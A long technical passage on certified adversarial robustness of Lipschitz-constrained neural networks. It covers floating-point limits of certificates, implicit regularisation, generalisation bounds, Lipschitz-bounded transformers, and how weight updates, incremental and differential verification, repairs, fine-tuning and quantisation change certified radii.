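for every other class i. The strict inequality rejects ties. All numbers are exact fractions of unlimited precision, so no rounding occurs in either stage. Square roots are the exception, since most are irrational, and a sound program has to replace them with slightly larger fractions.

The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks, so it cannot certify BRONet, LipNeXt or any other design in the results table. Extending it would require new proofs for convolutions, shifts and other activations. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

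They also acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. The specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results at every layer. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most η for every input in the region. The exact margin at x is then at least M − 2η, where M is the computed margin. After a perturbation δ, the exact lead over any rival is at least M − 2η − √2·L·‖δ‖, and rounding can remove another 2η from the computed lead. The certified radius becomes

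(M − 4η) / (√2 · L).

With M = 0.2, L = 1 and η = 0.0001, the radius hardly changes. But in bfloat16, the 16-bit format used to train LipNeXt, a single rounding can change a score near 2 by almost 0.008. With η = 0.008, the radius falls from 0.141 to 0.119, so the image is no longer certified at 36/255. Running the final evaluation in higher precision reduces this loss, but the certificate still requires a proven value of η. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit scores on a sample of images can only reveal errors that occur on those images.

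## How the constraint regularises the network

Regularisation is anything that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data that do not carry over to new inputs. A Lipschitz constraint does this in two ways. It rules out every function whose output changes faster than the constraint allows, which is explicit regularisation because the designer specifies the restriction. It also changes which of the remaining functions training selects, which is implicit regularisation in the strict sense.

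### What a 1-Lipschitz score can fit

A two-class classifier can assign classes by the sign of a single score f. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius at x is |f(x)|, because the score cannot reach zero within a shorter distance. If two training images of opposite class lie at distance d, and f classifies both correctly with scores a and −b, the Lipschitz condition gives a + b ≤ d. The smaller of the two certified radii, a and b, is therefore at most d/2, whatever the network's weights.

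This limit is attainable. Let d be the smallest distance between any two training images of opposite class, and give each image a score of d/2 or −d/2 according to its label. These scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair, and a classical extension theorem extends them to a 1-Lipschitz function on all inputs. The constraint therefore allows every labelling of distinct images and only limits the size of the scores. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, confirmed this by training a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent memorisation unless training also requires a margin.

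They also argue more generally that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predictions, so the constraint doesn't reduce expressive power for classification. (It does for regression, where the size of the output matters.) The argument is correct for functions but less useful for networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers, because rescaling every layer to be 1-Lipschitz divides the scores by the product of the layer constants instead of by L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet this product was about 10⁴⁰ times the steepest slope they measured. Dividing by it could leave scores too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent accurately.

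Requiring a margin limits what the network can memorise, but for images the limit is too high to rule out overfitting. Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz scores with magnitude at least m have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The limit does not depend on the size of the network, and they conclude that a designer can enlarge the network without risking overfitting if m is suitable. However, there are 2³⁰⁷² colour images of 32 × 32 pixels whose values are all 0 or 1, and any two of them lie at least 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz score can give them any labels with magnitude 0.5. The VC dimension at m = 0.5 therefore exceeds 10⁹⁰⁰, far more than the size of any training set.

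### Temperature replaces the weight scale

An unconstrained network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that as cross-entropy approaches zero on a training set with more than one label, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their convolutional network for MNIST digits, the spectral norm of the weights increased fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed near 99 per cent.

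A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this. Let τ be a fixed number that multiplies the scores before the loss. For two images of opposite class at distance d, the average cross-entropy is at least

log(1 + e^(−τd/2)),

because their scores, each counted as positive on the correct side, add up to at most d and the loss is convex. With d = 1, the minimum is 0.47 for τ = 1 and 0.007 for τ = 10. Béthune and colleagues call τ the temperature, although it is the inverse of the temperature t in the margin losses above. Since τ·f has Lipschitz constant τ when f has constant 1, raising τ has the same effect on the loss as relaxing the constraint.

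This example shows how τ changes the decision boundary. Two classes of equal size lie on a line. Class A has 90 per cent of its points at position 0 and 10 per cent at position 2. Class B has 10 per cent at position 1 and 90 per cent at position 3. The table gives the 1-Lipschitz scores that minimise cross-entropy. A positive score means class A.

| τ | Score at 0 (A) | Score at 1 (B) | Score at 2 (A) | Score at 3 (B) | Accuracy |
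|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.61 | 100% |

At τ = 1, the best function misclassifies the two small groups and certifies a radius of 1.5 for the large ones. Once τ exceeds log 17, or about 2.8, the best function classifies every point correctly, and all the radii approach d/2 = 0.5 as τ grows. The same functions are available at both settings, so the results differ only because τ changes which function minimises the loss. The low setting filters out noise if the small groups are labelling errors, but it underfits if they are rare, genuine members of their class.

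Béthune and colleagues observed this in a network trained on two classes, each with a large and a small cluster in the same 90 to 10 proportion. As τ approaches zero, training maximises only the average score on the correct side. They prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate close to 50 per cent even if the classes do not overlap.

They then varied τ and the share of CIFAR-10 images used for training, from 2 to 100 per cent. With a low τ, training and validation accuracy were close after relatively few images, but both levelled off early. A higher τ allowed a better fit but needed more images to bring the two accuracies close together. An unconstrained network overfitted severely. Since the 1-Lipschitz networks differed only in τ and the number of images, the comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

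The margin required in training evidently causes some of the loss of clean accuracy in certified networks. With a well-chosen loss function, a 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained for certified radius without extra data, reached 85.0 per cent. The training set-ups also differ in other ways, so the margin may not explain the whole gap.

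### The spectrally normalised margin bound

A generalisation bound limits the error on new inputs using quantities that can be computed from the training data and the weights. The best-known one based on Lipschitz constants comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

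test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·R·log W / (γn) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

Here W is the largest layer width, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The spectral complexity R is

R = ( Π ρ_i·‖A_i‖ ) · ( Σ ( ‖A_i − M_i‖_rows / ‖A_i‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The first factor is the product bound, where A_i are the weight matrices, ‖A_i‖ their spectral norms and ρ_i the Lipschitz constants of the activations. In the second factor, ‖·‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, and M_i is a fixed reference matrix, such as zero for an ordinary layer or the identity for a residual one. The second factor grows with the number of directions in which the layers differ from their reference matrices.

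*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing R by γ is essential, because scaling up the last layer would otherwise shrink the bound without changing any prediction.

The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. For ten orthogonal layers of size 3,072 × 3,072 with 1-Lipschitz activations and zero reference matrices, the first factor is 1, but the second is 10^1.5 × 3,072, or about 97,000. With 50,000 training images of length about 30 and γ = 0.2, the complexity term is roughly 520,000 before any hidden constants. Reducing it to 1 would require a training set about 270 billion times larger. Orthogonal layers maximise the second factor among square layers with spectral norm 1, since all their rows have the greatest possible length. This doesn't prove that they generalise worse, because the bound is only an upper limit.

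Bartlett and colleagues instead use the bound to compare networks. They trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain gradient descent and no regularisation. The margins looked similar for both sets of labels, but once divided by spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for the random labels. The product of the spectral norms tracked the gap between test and training error but kept rising after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

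These results are evidence of implicit regularisation, because the same architecture and optimiser found less complex functions when the labels had a pattern to learn. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, did not visibly widen the normalised margins.

### Why a smooth fit to noisy data needs many parameters

A small Lipschitz constant also makes noisy labels harder to fit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with k input dimensions and a model with p parameters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that contain random noise of variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

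(ε/σ) · √(nk/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples ordinarily takes about n parameters, but fitting them below the noise level with a constant of order 1 takes about n·k.

The proof assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average for almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs of length about 1 have this property when their dimension k is high. Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1, and fix an L-Lipschitz function before drawing the data. The function's average cannot be close to both 1 and −1, so there is at least one of these values that the function takes with probability at most about exp(−k/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nk/L²). A model with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.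 The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nk/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nk/p).

For CIFAR-10, n·k is 154 million. By this scaling, a model with 10 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 3.9, with inputs rescaled to length 1. The proven bound is much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives explicit but unoptimised constants, including a factor of 1/512. With those constants, Gaussian inputs and a data set of this size, the bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The formula shows how L, n and p trade off, but it does not give a usable minimum model size.

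The scaling suggests why the constraint can help a moderately sized network generalise. If L is small and p is far below n·k, the model cannot fit the noise closely, but it may also fail to fit unusual but correctly labelled examples. The network that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels is consistent with this, because it only had to get the sign or order of the scores right. Scaling very small scores up to the size of the labels would also raise the Lipschitz constant.

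Bubeck and Sellke apply the formula to ImageNet in a passage they call highly speculative. They assume 14 million images, and an effective dimension of only a few thousand because natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. This gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a robust model. The part of ImageNet that researchers usually train on has about 1.2 million images, which reduces the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, which is within that range, but it certifies fewer than half of the test images.

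This is consistent with the law, which gives a necessary size that may not be sufficient. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models, whose first layer stays at its random initial weights, remain fragile at any size. Designers can avoid the size requirement by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and shows that very large data sets can hurt robust interpolation. As points fill a bounded region, examples with conflicting labels get closer together, and d/2 shrinks. According to Peter, the resulting lower bound on L grows like n^(1/k). For 50,000 examples, this factor is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.1 in 15 dimensions, so the effect matters only if the effective dimension is low.

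### What ordinary training selects

Networks trained without any constraint show how much smoothness training provides on its own. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR images, with up to 20 per cent of the labels altered and without weight decay or batch normalisation. They measured the typical slope at the training points, which rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit every training label, and fell as they grew further. Test error followed the same pattern, known as double descent. Every network beyond the peak fitted the training set, and the loss included no explicit penalty to make the wider ones smoother.

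Part of the explanation lies in a link between sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs. Let g be the gradient of an output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations, the values W₁x + b. The gradient with respect to W₁ has length ‖g‖·‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖. Therefore

input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · weight gradient.

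If training settles at weights where small changes barely affect the output, and ‖W₁‖ stays moderate, the output can't be very sensitive to the input either. Gamba and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also peaked at the width where the networks could first fit all the labels. This result is a correlation across widths, and they averaged their measure over training points, so it can't support a certificate.

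This preference also doesn't keep the Lipschitz constant small in absolute terms. Khromov and Singh tracked ordinary ReLU networks during training on MNIST1D, a small synthetic data set. The steepest slope at any training point grew 63-fold in a network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. The slope also rose with a squared-error loss, so cross-entropy's incentive to scale up scores cannot be the only cause.

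The largest slope at the training points is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, but it can be fairly close to L. In a two-dimensional problem, Khromov and Singh obtained 136 from the training points, 144 from a million points across the whole input region, and 389 from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. The steepest slopes occurred near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it.

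### Transformers with enforced bounds

Language models are a demanding test of the constraint because they have to react strongly to some small changes in their input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose weight norms stayed below a chosen cap after every update. They removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. They calculated the Lipschitz bound by multiplying and adding the constants of the network's parts, using a separate bound on activation size for attention. The bound measures distance as the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, so its values are not comparable with those for image classifiers.

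The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 |
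| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model underfits badly. The constrained model that matched the baseline needed four times as many tokens, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large for a useful certificate. Its true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the network operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes.

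Some of the underfitting at a bound of 10 may therefore come from the looseness of the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that loose bounds cause excessive regularisation. In the earlier example with diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), the product bound is 4 and the true constant is 1. Rescaling the weights to bring the bound down to 1 would reduce the true constant to 0.25. A tighter bound would allow the true constant to be closer to the limit.

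### Constraint or optimiser

Newhouse and colleagues had better results with small models. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. But the baseline was larger and used a different optimiser, and the researchers acknowledge that the optimiser or other training settings may explain the gain.

Their optimiser, Muon, makes it hard to separate the two explanations, because it limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η. Weight decay of strength λ first shrinks the weights W by a factor of 1 − λη, so the new norm is at most

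(1 − λη)·‖W‖ + η.

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ before a Muon update with weight decay λ, it is also at most 1/λ afterwards. With λ = 0.1, for example, a spectral norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. Muon with ordinary weight decay therefore enforces a Lipschitz bound on each linear layer. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not limit the spectral norm of its updates in this way, so the same weight decay gives no comparable guarantee.

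The spectral soft cap in the table also relies on the limited size of Muon's updates. It replaces each singular value s by u + αu³, where u = s − αs³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 barely changes. Weight decay would shrink both by the same proportion. The program chooses α just large enough to cancel the largest increase that one update could cause.

To compare optimisers, Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers. With the same method of constraining the weights, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, so the optimiser accounts for at least part of the improvement. When they kept Muon and varied the constraint in a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the best three methods came within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean images with ordinary weight decay.

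Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same clean accuracy of about 45 per cent. One was trained using Muon with the soft cap, and the other using AdamW with weight decay. Converted to Euclidean distance, their Lipschitz bounds were about 0.87 and 435 respectively. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the adversarial perturbations grew. The networks differed in both optimiser and constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

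The clearest effect of the constraint alone was to stabilise training. Newhouse and colleagues could train the 145-million-parameter transformers without layer normalisation as long as they capped the weight norms. When they removed the cap from the same architecture, training diverged.

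## What one weight update does to a certificate

An update can make an old certified radius wrong even if every layer stays 1-Lipschitz. The radius is M/(√2·L), where M is the margin at a given input and L is the network's Lipschitz bound, and the constraint controls only L. Training cannot push the bound of a parameterised layer above 1, but it can shrink or eliminate the margin.

Suppose a network has a single orthogonal layer whose weight matrix W is the 2 × 2 identity. For the input x = (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 0, the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 0.707. If an update rotates W by 45 degrees, both scores become 0.707 and the radius falls to zero. If the update instead swaps the two rows of W, the radius is still 0.707, but for the other class. W stays orthogonal in both cases, so checking its spectral norm would detect neither change.

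### Swapping one layer at a time

To carry the old certificate over, we have to bound how far the update can move the scores at x. Suppose layer k of the old network F computes σ(W_k h + b_k), where σ is 1-Lipschitz, and the update changes W_k to W′_k = W_k + ΔW_k. Let h(k) be the output of the old network's first k layers on input x, with h(0) = x.

Now replace the old layers with the new ones one at a time, starting from the last. Let G_k be the hybrid network whose first k layers are old and whose remaining layers are new. With K layers in total, G_K is the old network F and G_0 is the new network F′. G_k and G_(k−1) differ only in layer k, and in both of them that layer receives h(k−1). Its output therefore differs by at most ‖ΔW_k‖·‖h(k−1)‖, and the new layers after it can stretch this difference by at most the product of their norms. Adding up all K swaps with the triangle inequality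 gives

‖F′(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σ_k ( Π_(j>k) ‖W′_j‖ ) · ‖ΔW_k‖ · ‖h(k−1)‖ = B.

If the update also changes the biases, ‖Δb_k‖ joins ‖ΔW_k‖·‖h(k−1)‖ in each term.

The gap between two scores changes by at most √2 times the length of the whole change, as in the derivation of the original radius. The winning class therefore keeps a lead of at least M − √2·B, and if this is positive,

new radius ≥ (M − √2·B) / (√2·L′),

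where L′ is a Lipschitz bound for the new network. When L and L′ are both 1, this is the old radius minus B.

An example network has three bias-free ReLU layers that are 1-Lipschitz before and after the update. No activation vector is longer than 10, each ΔW has norm 0.01, and M = 1. Each layer contributes 1 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so B = 0.3 and the guaranteed radius falls from 0.707 to 0.407. If the update doesn't keep the layers 1-Lipschitz, each new weight norm may be as large as 1.01. In that worst case, B is 0.303, L′ is 1.030 and the guaranteed radius is 0.392.

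The bound gets stricter with depth. In a 50-layer network with the same activations and margin, it leaves a certified radius only if the average ΔW has a norm below 0.0014. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) derives similar bounds for deep linear networks and finds that the bounds grow roughly exponentially with the size of the change per layer. For 50 bias-free layers of norm 1 and changes of norm 0.03, the scores could move by up to 3.4 times the input's length if the new norms may rise to 1.03. If the norms stay at 1, which keeps the layers 1-Lipschitz, the limit is 1.5 times the input's length.

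*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) makes the swaps in the opposite order. It perturbs the early matrices first, so each term contains the new network's activations and the old norms of the later layers. An advantage of the version above is that it uses the old activation norms, which are available before anyone runs the new network. In both versions, unchanged layers contribute nothing. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* likewise includes terms only for layers in a chosen set, though it measures distance differently.

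B is nearly tight for the 45-degree rotation, where ΔW has norm 0.765 and the guaranteed lead is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, close to the true value of 0. But B can also be far too large. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, together with the matching columns of the next matrix, changes both matrices but leaves every output the same. For example, with two 2 × 2 identity layers and x = (1, 0), swapping the two hidden neurons gives B = 4 although the scores do not change. The bound therefore suits small updates but is useless for a network retrained from a new random start.

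### Recomputing the margin

If an input is still available, recomputing its certificate is better than using B. One forward pass through the new network gives the exact new margin M′, and the certified radius is M′/(√2·L′). If the carried-over bound is positive, the recomputed radius is at least as large. Computing L′ takes one norm calculation per changed layer, and the same value applies to every input. For a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, full recertification therefore takes little more computation than classifying the inputs again.

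The carried-over bound is useful when the inputs are unavailable. A hospital might have stored margins and activation norms but deleted the scans, or might want a guarantee for scans it has not yet received. In a bias-free 1-Lipschitz network whose activation functions map zero to zero, no activation vector has a larger norm than the input, so B is at most ‖x‖·Σ‖ΔW_k‖. This limits B for every input up to a given norm, but the guarantee still requires the old margin at each input. Scrivens's ball verifier also uses the carried-over bound to limit an update before it takes effect.

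### Reusing an earlier proof

Recomputing the margin is enough only if L′ is small. Without a usable Lipschitz bound, a certificate requires a solver, which may take seconds or minutes per input. Incremental verification reuses work from verifying the old network to save some of that time.

Many exact verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a rough lower bound on the winning class's lead over the whole region. If the bound is negative but the verifier finds no real adversarial example, it picks a ReLU neuron and bounds the active and inactive cases separately, which makes each bound more precise. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case, producing a tree of cases.

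*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the old network's tree instead of a single case. IVAN removes splits that barely improved the bound and, for further splits, favours neurons that worked well before. Every neuron is either active or inactive whatever the weights are, so the old cases still cover all possibilities. IVAN computes new bounds for each case, so the result is as reliable as a proof from scratch.

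In the best case, this cut the time for one handwritten digit from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds, a 43-fold speed-up, by shrinking the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Ugare and colleagues report much lower average speed-ups, with geometric means of 2.4 for image classifiers and 3.8 for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The table shows how the speed-up depended on the update. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting again.

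| Network | Rounding to 16 bits | Rounding to 8 bits | Random change of 2% per weight | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

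At 10 per cent, the old tree led to poor splits, and four of the five networks took longer. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by even 2 per cent is a larger overall change than typical quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning. But they tested only quantisation and random changes, so the speed-up after a real round of training is uncertain.

They also prove a condition under which the old tree is guaranteed to suffice after a change to the last layer alone. For a given rival class, the Frobenius norm of ΔW must be at most the proven lead divided by √2·η, where η is the greatest length of any activation entering the last layer over the region. For a single layer, this is nearly the same condition as M > √2·B, except that the lead and the activation are taken over a whole region instead of at one point.

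Some parts of a proof are harder to reuse after a weight update. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of neuron states that a solver has already ruled out, but only across different questions about one fixed network. Changing the weights may make a ruled-out combination possible.

Another option is a proof template, which is a box of activations at some layer from which the verifier has already proved that the later layers give the right class. If the activations for a new query fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the later layers. The template stays valid after an update that changes only the layers before the box, but a change to the later layers requires a new proof. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates mainly for many queries to one network and found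 that they can slow verification. When different queries leave different neurons undecided, a box large enough to cover all the queries is often too large for the verifier to prove anything from it. Their method, which skips templates that are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

For randomised smoothing, the counterpart of B is a probability. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, run the original and the modified network on the same noisy inputs and estimate how often they disagree. As *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the method, the new radius is at least

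σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ), provided that p − ζ > 0.5.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the proven probability of the winning class, ζ the bound on disagreement and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.02, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59. Estimating a small ζ takes fewer samples than estimating p again, for example 10,000 instead of 100,000. Certifying this way was up to 4.1 times faster than starting again.

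### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds F′ − F directly over a region of inputs. Suppose the old network computes 2.1x, the new one computes 2x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Analysing the networks separately gives output ranges of ±2.1 and ±2, which guarantee only that the outputs differ by at most 4.1. The true maximum difference is 0.1, because both networks receive the same x.

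Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, therefore pass ranges through both networks in step and track the difference at every neuron. If the final range is too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again. They rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 limits on the change in a score. ReluDiff proved 745, while neither of the two general verifiers proved more than 413. For one property of 42 aircraft networks, ReluDiff took 47 seconds, while the faster of the two verifiers took more than six hours.

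ReluDiff reached its limit on the largest digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden neurons. It proved 22 of 100 cases there when every pixel could change by 3 of its 255 brightness levels. It also requires the two networks to have identical structure. The digit proofs only showed that the target class's score changed by less than 1. To conclude from such bounds that the prediction stays the same, one would need a bound for every class, and the old network's top score would have to exceed every other score by at least 2.

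*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) examined this gap with a tool called VeryDiff, which was tested on pruned networks, some of which had also been trained further. VeryDiff was much faster at proving that scores stay close, but tracking the difference slowed proofs that the predicted class stays the same.

Suppose the update changes the winning class's lead by at most 0.1. If the old lead is only known to be positive, the new lead could be as low as −0.1, so the limit on the change doesn't guarantee the same prediction. If the old lead was at least 0.1, the prediction cannot change. Teuber and colleagues therefore prove agreement only for inputs on which the old network was confident. A softmax probability of at least δ implies a lead of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) over every other class, which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9.

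VeryDiff proved 77 such properties on networks that classify particle jets at CERN, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved 18. On properties that both could prove, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of over 300. For three of the networks, though, the guarantees are very narrow, because both tools could only cover inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9999999. Teuber and colleagues warn that VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart.

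These speed-ups are relative to solvers that start from scratch. They are useful mainly for networks not designed to have a small L, because certifying a 1-Lipschitz network after the update takes only a forward pass.

### Repairs with their own certificate

Some updates are meant to correct particular mistakes. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired two text classifiers, DistilBERT and BERT, that had misclassified sentences from a collection of adversarial examples. WARP changes only the dense layer just before the final one. It approximates each margin as a linear function of the weight change, then searches for a small change that gives every misclassified sentence an approximate margin of at least 1. The change must also give an approximate margin of at least 0.3 to every sentence in a second set, whose classifications should stay the same. WARP repeats the approximation and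 search until the true margins of the repaired sentences reach 1.

WARP corrected the predictions for every sentence in the repair set, which had between 47 and 108 sentences depending on the model and task. In the second set, the linear approximation left 2 of 800 margins below 0.3 in one sentiment model and 14 of 800 in the other, but all the predictions stayed correct. Accuracy fell on sentences outside both sets. For DistilBERT, it dropped from 98.2 to 91.4 per cent on classifying sentiment and from 99.2 to 83.8 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on new adversarial sentences for the sentiment task rose from 22.3 to 69.0 per cent.

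Each repaired sentence also gets a certified radius of M/(2L), where L is the product of the norms of the last two layers. The printed proof assumes that the margin changes by at most L·‖δ‖, but the correct limit is √2·L·‖δ‖. The radius is still valid because it is smaller than M/(√2·L), the radius that the correct limit gives.

A more serious limitation is that the radius applies to the vector entering the repaired layer, not to the text. The attention blocks that produce this vector have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the certificate doesn't translate into a number of words an attacker may change. For DistilBERT on sentiment, the median radius was 0.21, and random perturbations typically first changed a prediction at about 25 times the radius. Only 5 of 1,207 new adversarial sentences came within 20 times the radius of the nearest repaired one. The certificates therefore don't explain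 the empirical improvement on new attacks.

A control experiment by Hsu and colleagues shows that a few certificates are little evidence about the rest of a network. When they left out the second set of sentences, the median certified radius rose fivefold to 1.06, but accuracy on other sentences fell to 0.8 per cent.

### Fine-tuning without a constraint

Fine-tuning usually has no such conditions. It continues training on new data and changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) attacked models repeatedly during fine-tuning. They started with a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and adapted it to new data sets using seven methods. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1/255.

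On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, four of the methods reached about 90 per cent clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 per cent near step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end of training. Someone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed this decline because clean accuracy was high. The decline was slightly more gradual for methods that add or change weights in or around the attention layers.

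These figures are evidence that robustness can fall within a few hundred steps while accuracy holds up. Nothing in a certified network's initial weights would prevent the same decline once the constraint is gone. But the figures do not measure how quickly fine-tuning destroys deliberately trained robustness, because the original transformer had no certificate and no adversarial training. They also come from attacks, which give only an upper limit on robustness.

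The constraint can disappear unnoticed if someone downloads a parameterised network's stored matrices and fine-tunes them directly, because no formula then keeps the norms at 1. If every norm in a 50-layer network drifts up to 1.01, all the certified radii shrink by 39 per cent even if no margin changes. The remedy is to fine-tune the free parameters instead, or to recompute L′ afterwards and accept the smaller radii.

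The effect also depends on which weights the update changes. BitFit, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, changes only the biases. In a network of dense or convolutional layers, this changes the margins but not a Lipschitz bound computed from the weight matrices. Retraining only the last layer changes one factor in the product, so B has one term.

### Changes that break the derivation

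The layer-by-layer argument assumes that every old layer has a counterpart with weights of the same shape. An added layer can still fit if its input and output have the same size, because the old network is equivalent to one with an identity layer in that place. If the new layer maps its input h to g(h), its term in B is ‖g(h) − h‖ times the norms of the later layers. For an adapter, which adds a small trainable branch a(h) to h, ‖g(h) − h‖ equals ‖a(h)‖. This is zero at first if the branch starts with zero output, but L′ can grow by a factor of up to 1 + Lip(a) during training. If the added layer changes the width of the network, there is no identity layer to compare it with, so the margin and L′ must be recalculated. B is infinite if a later layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, as with standard attention.

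Quantisation can mean rounding the stored weights or rounding the activations while the network runs, and many systems do both. Rounding the weights is an ordinary update, with the rounding errors as ΔW, although it can push the norm of an orthogonal matrix slightly above 1. Rounding the activations is a step function, so two almost identical inputs can give different outputs, and no finite Lipschitz constant applies. The radius then needs the allowance for rounding errors described earlier, which can be large. If a layer rounds 1,024 activations to multiples of 0.05, each error is at most 0.025, but together they can form a vector of length 0.8. In the three-layer example, an error vector of that length in just one layer could cancel the whole margin.

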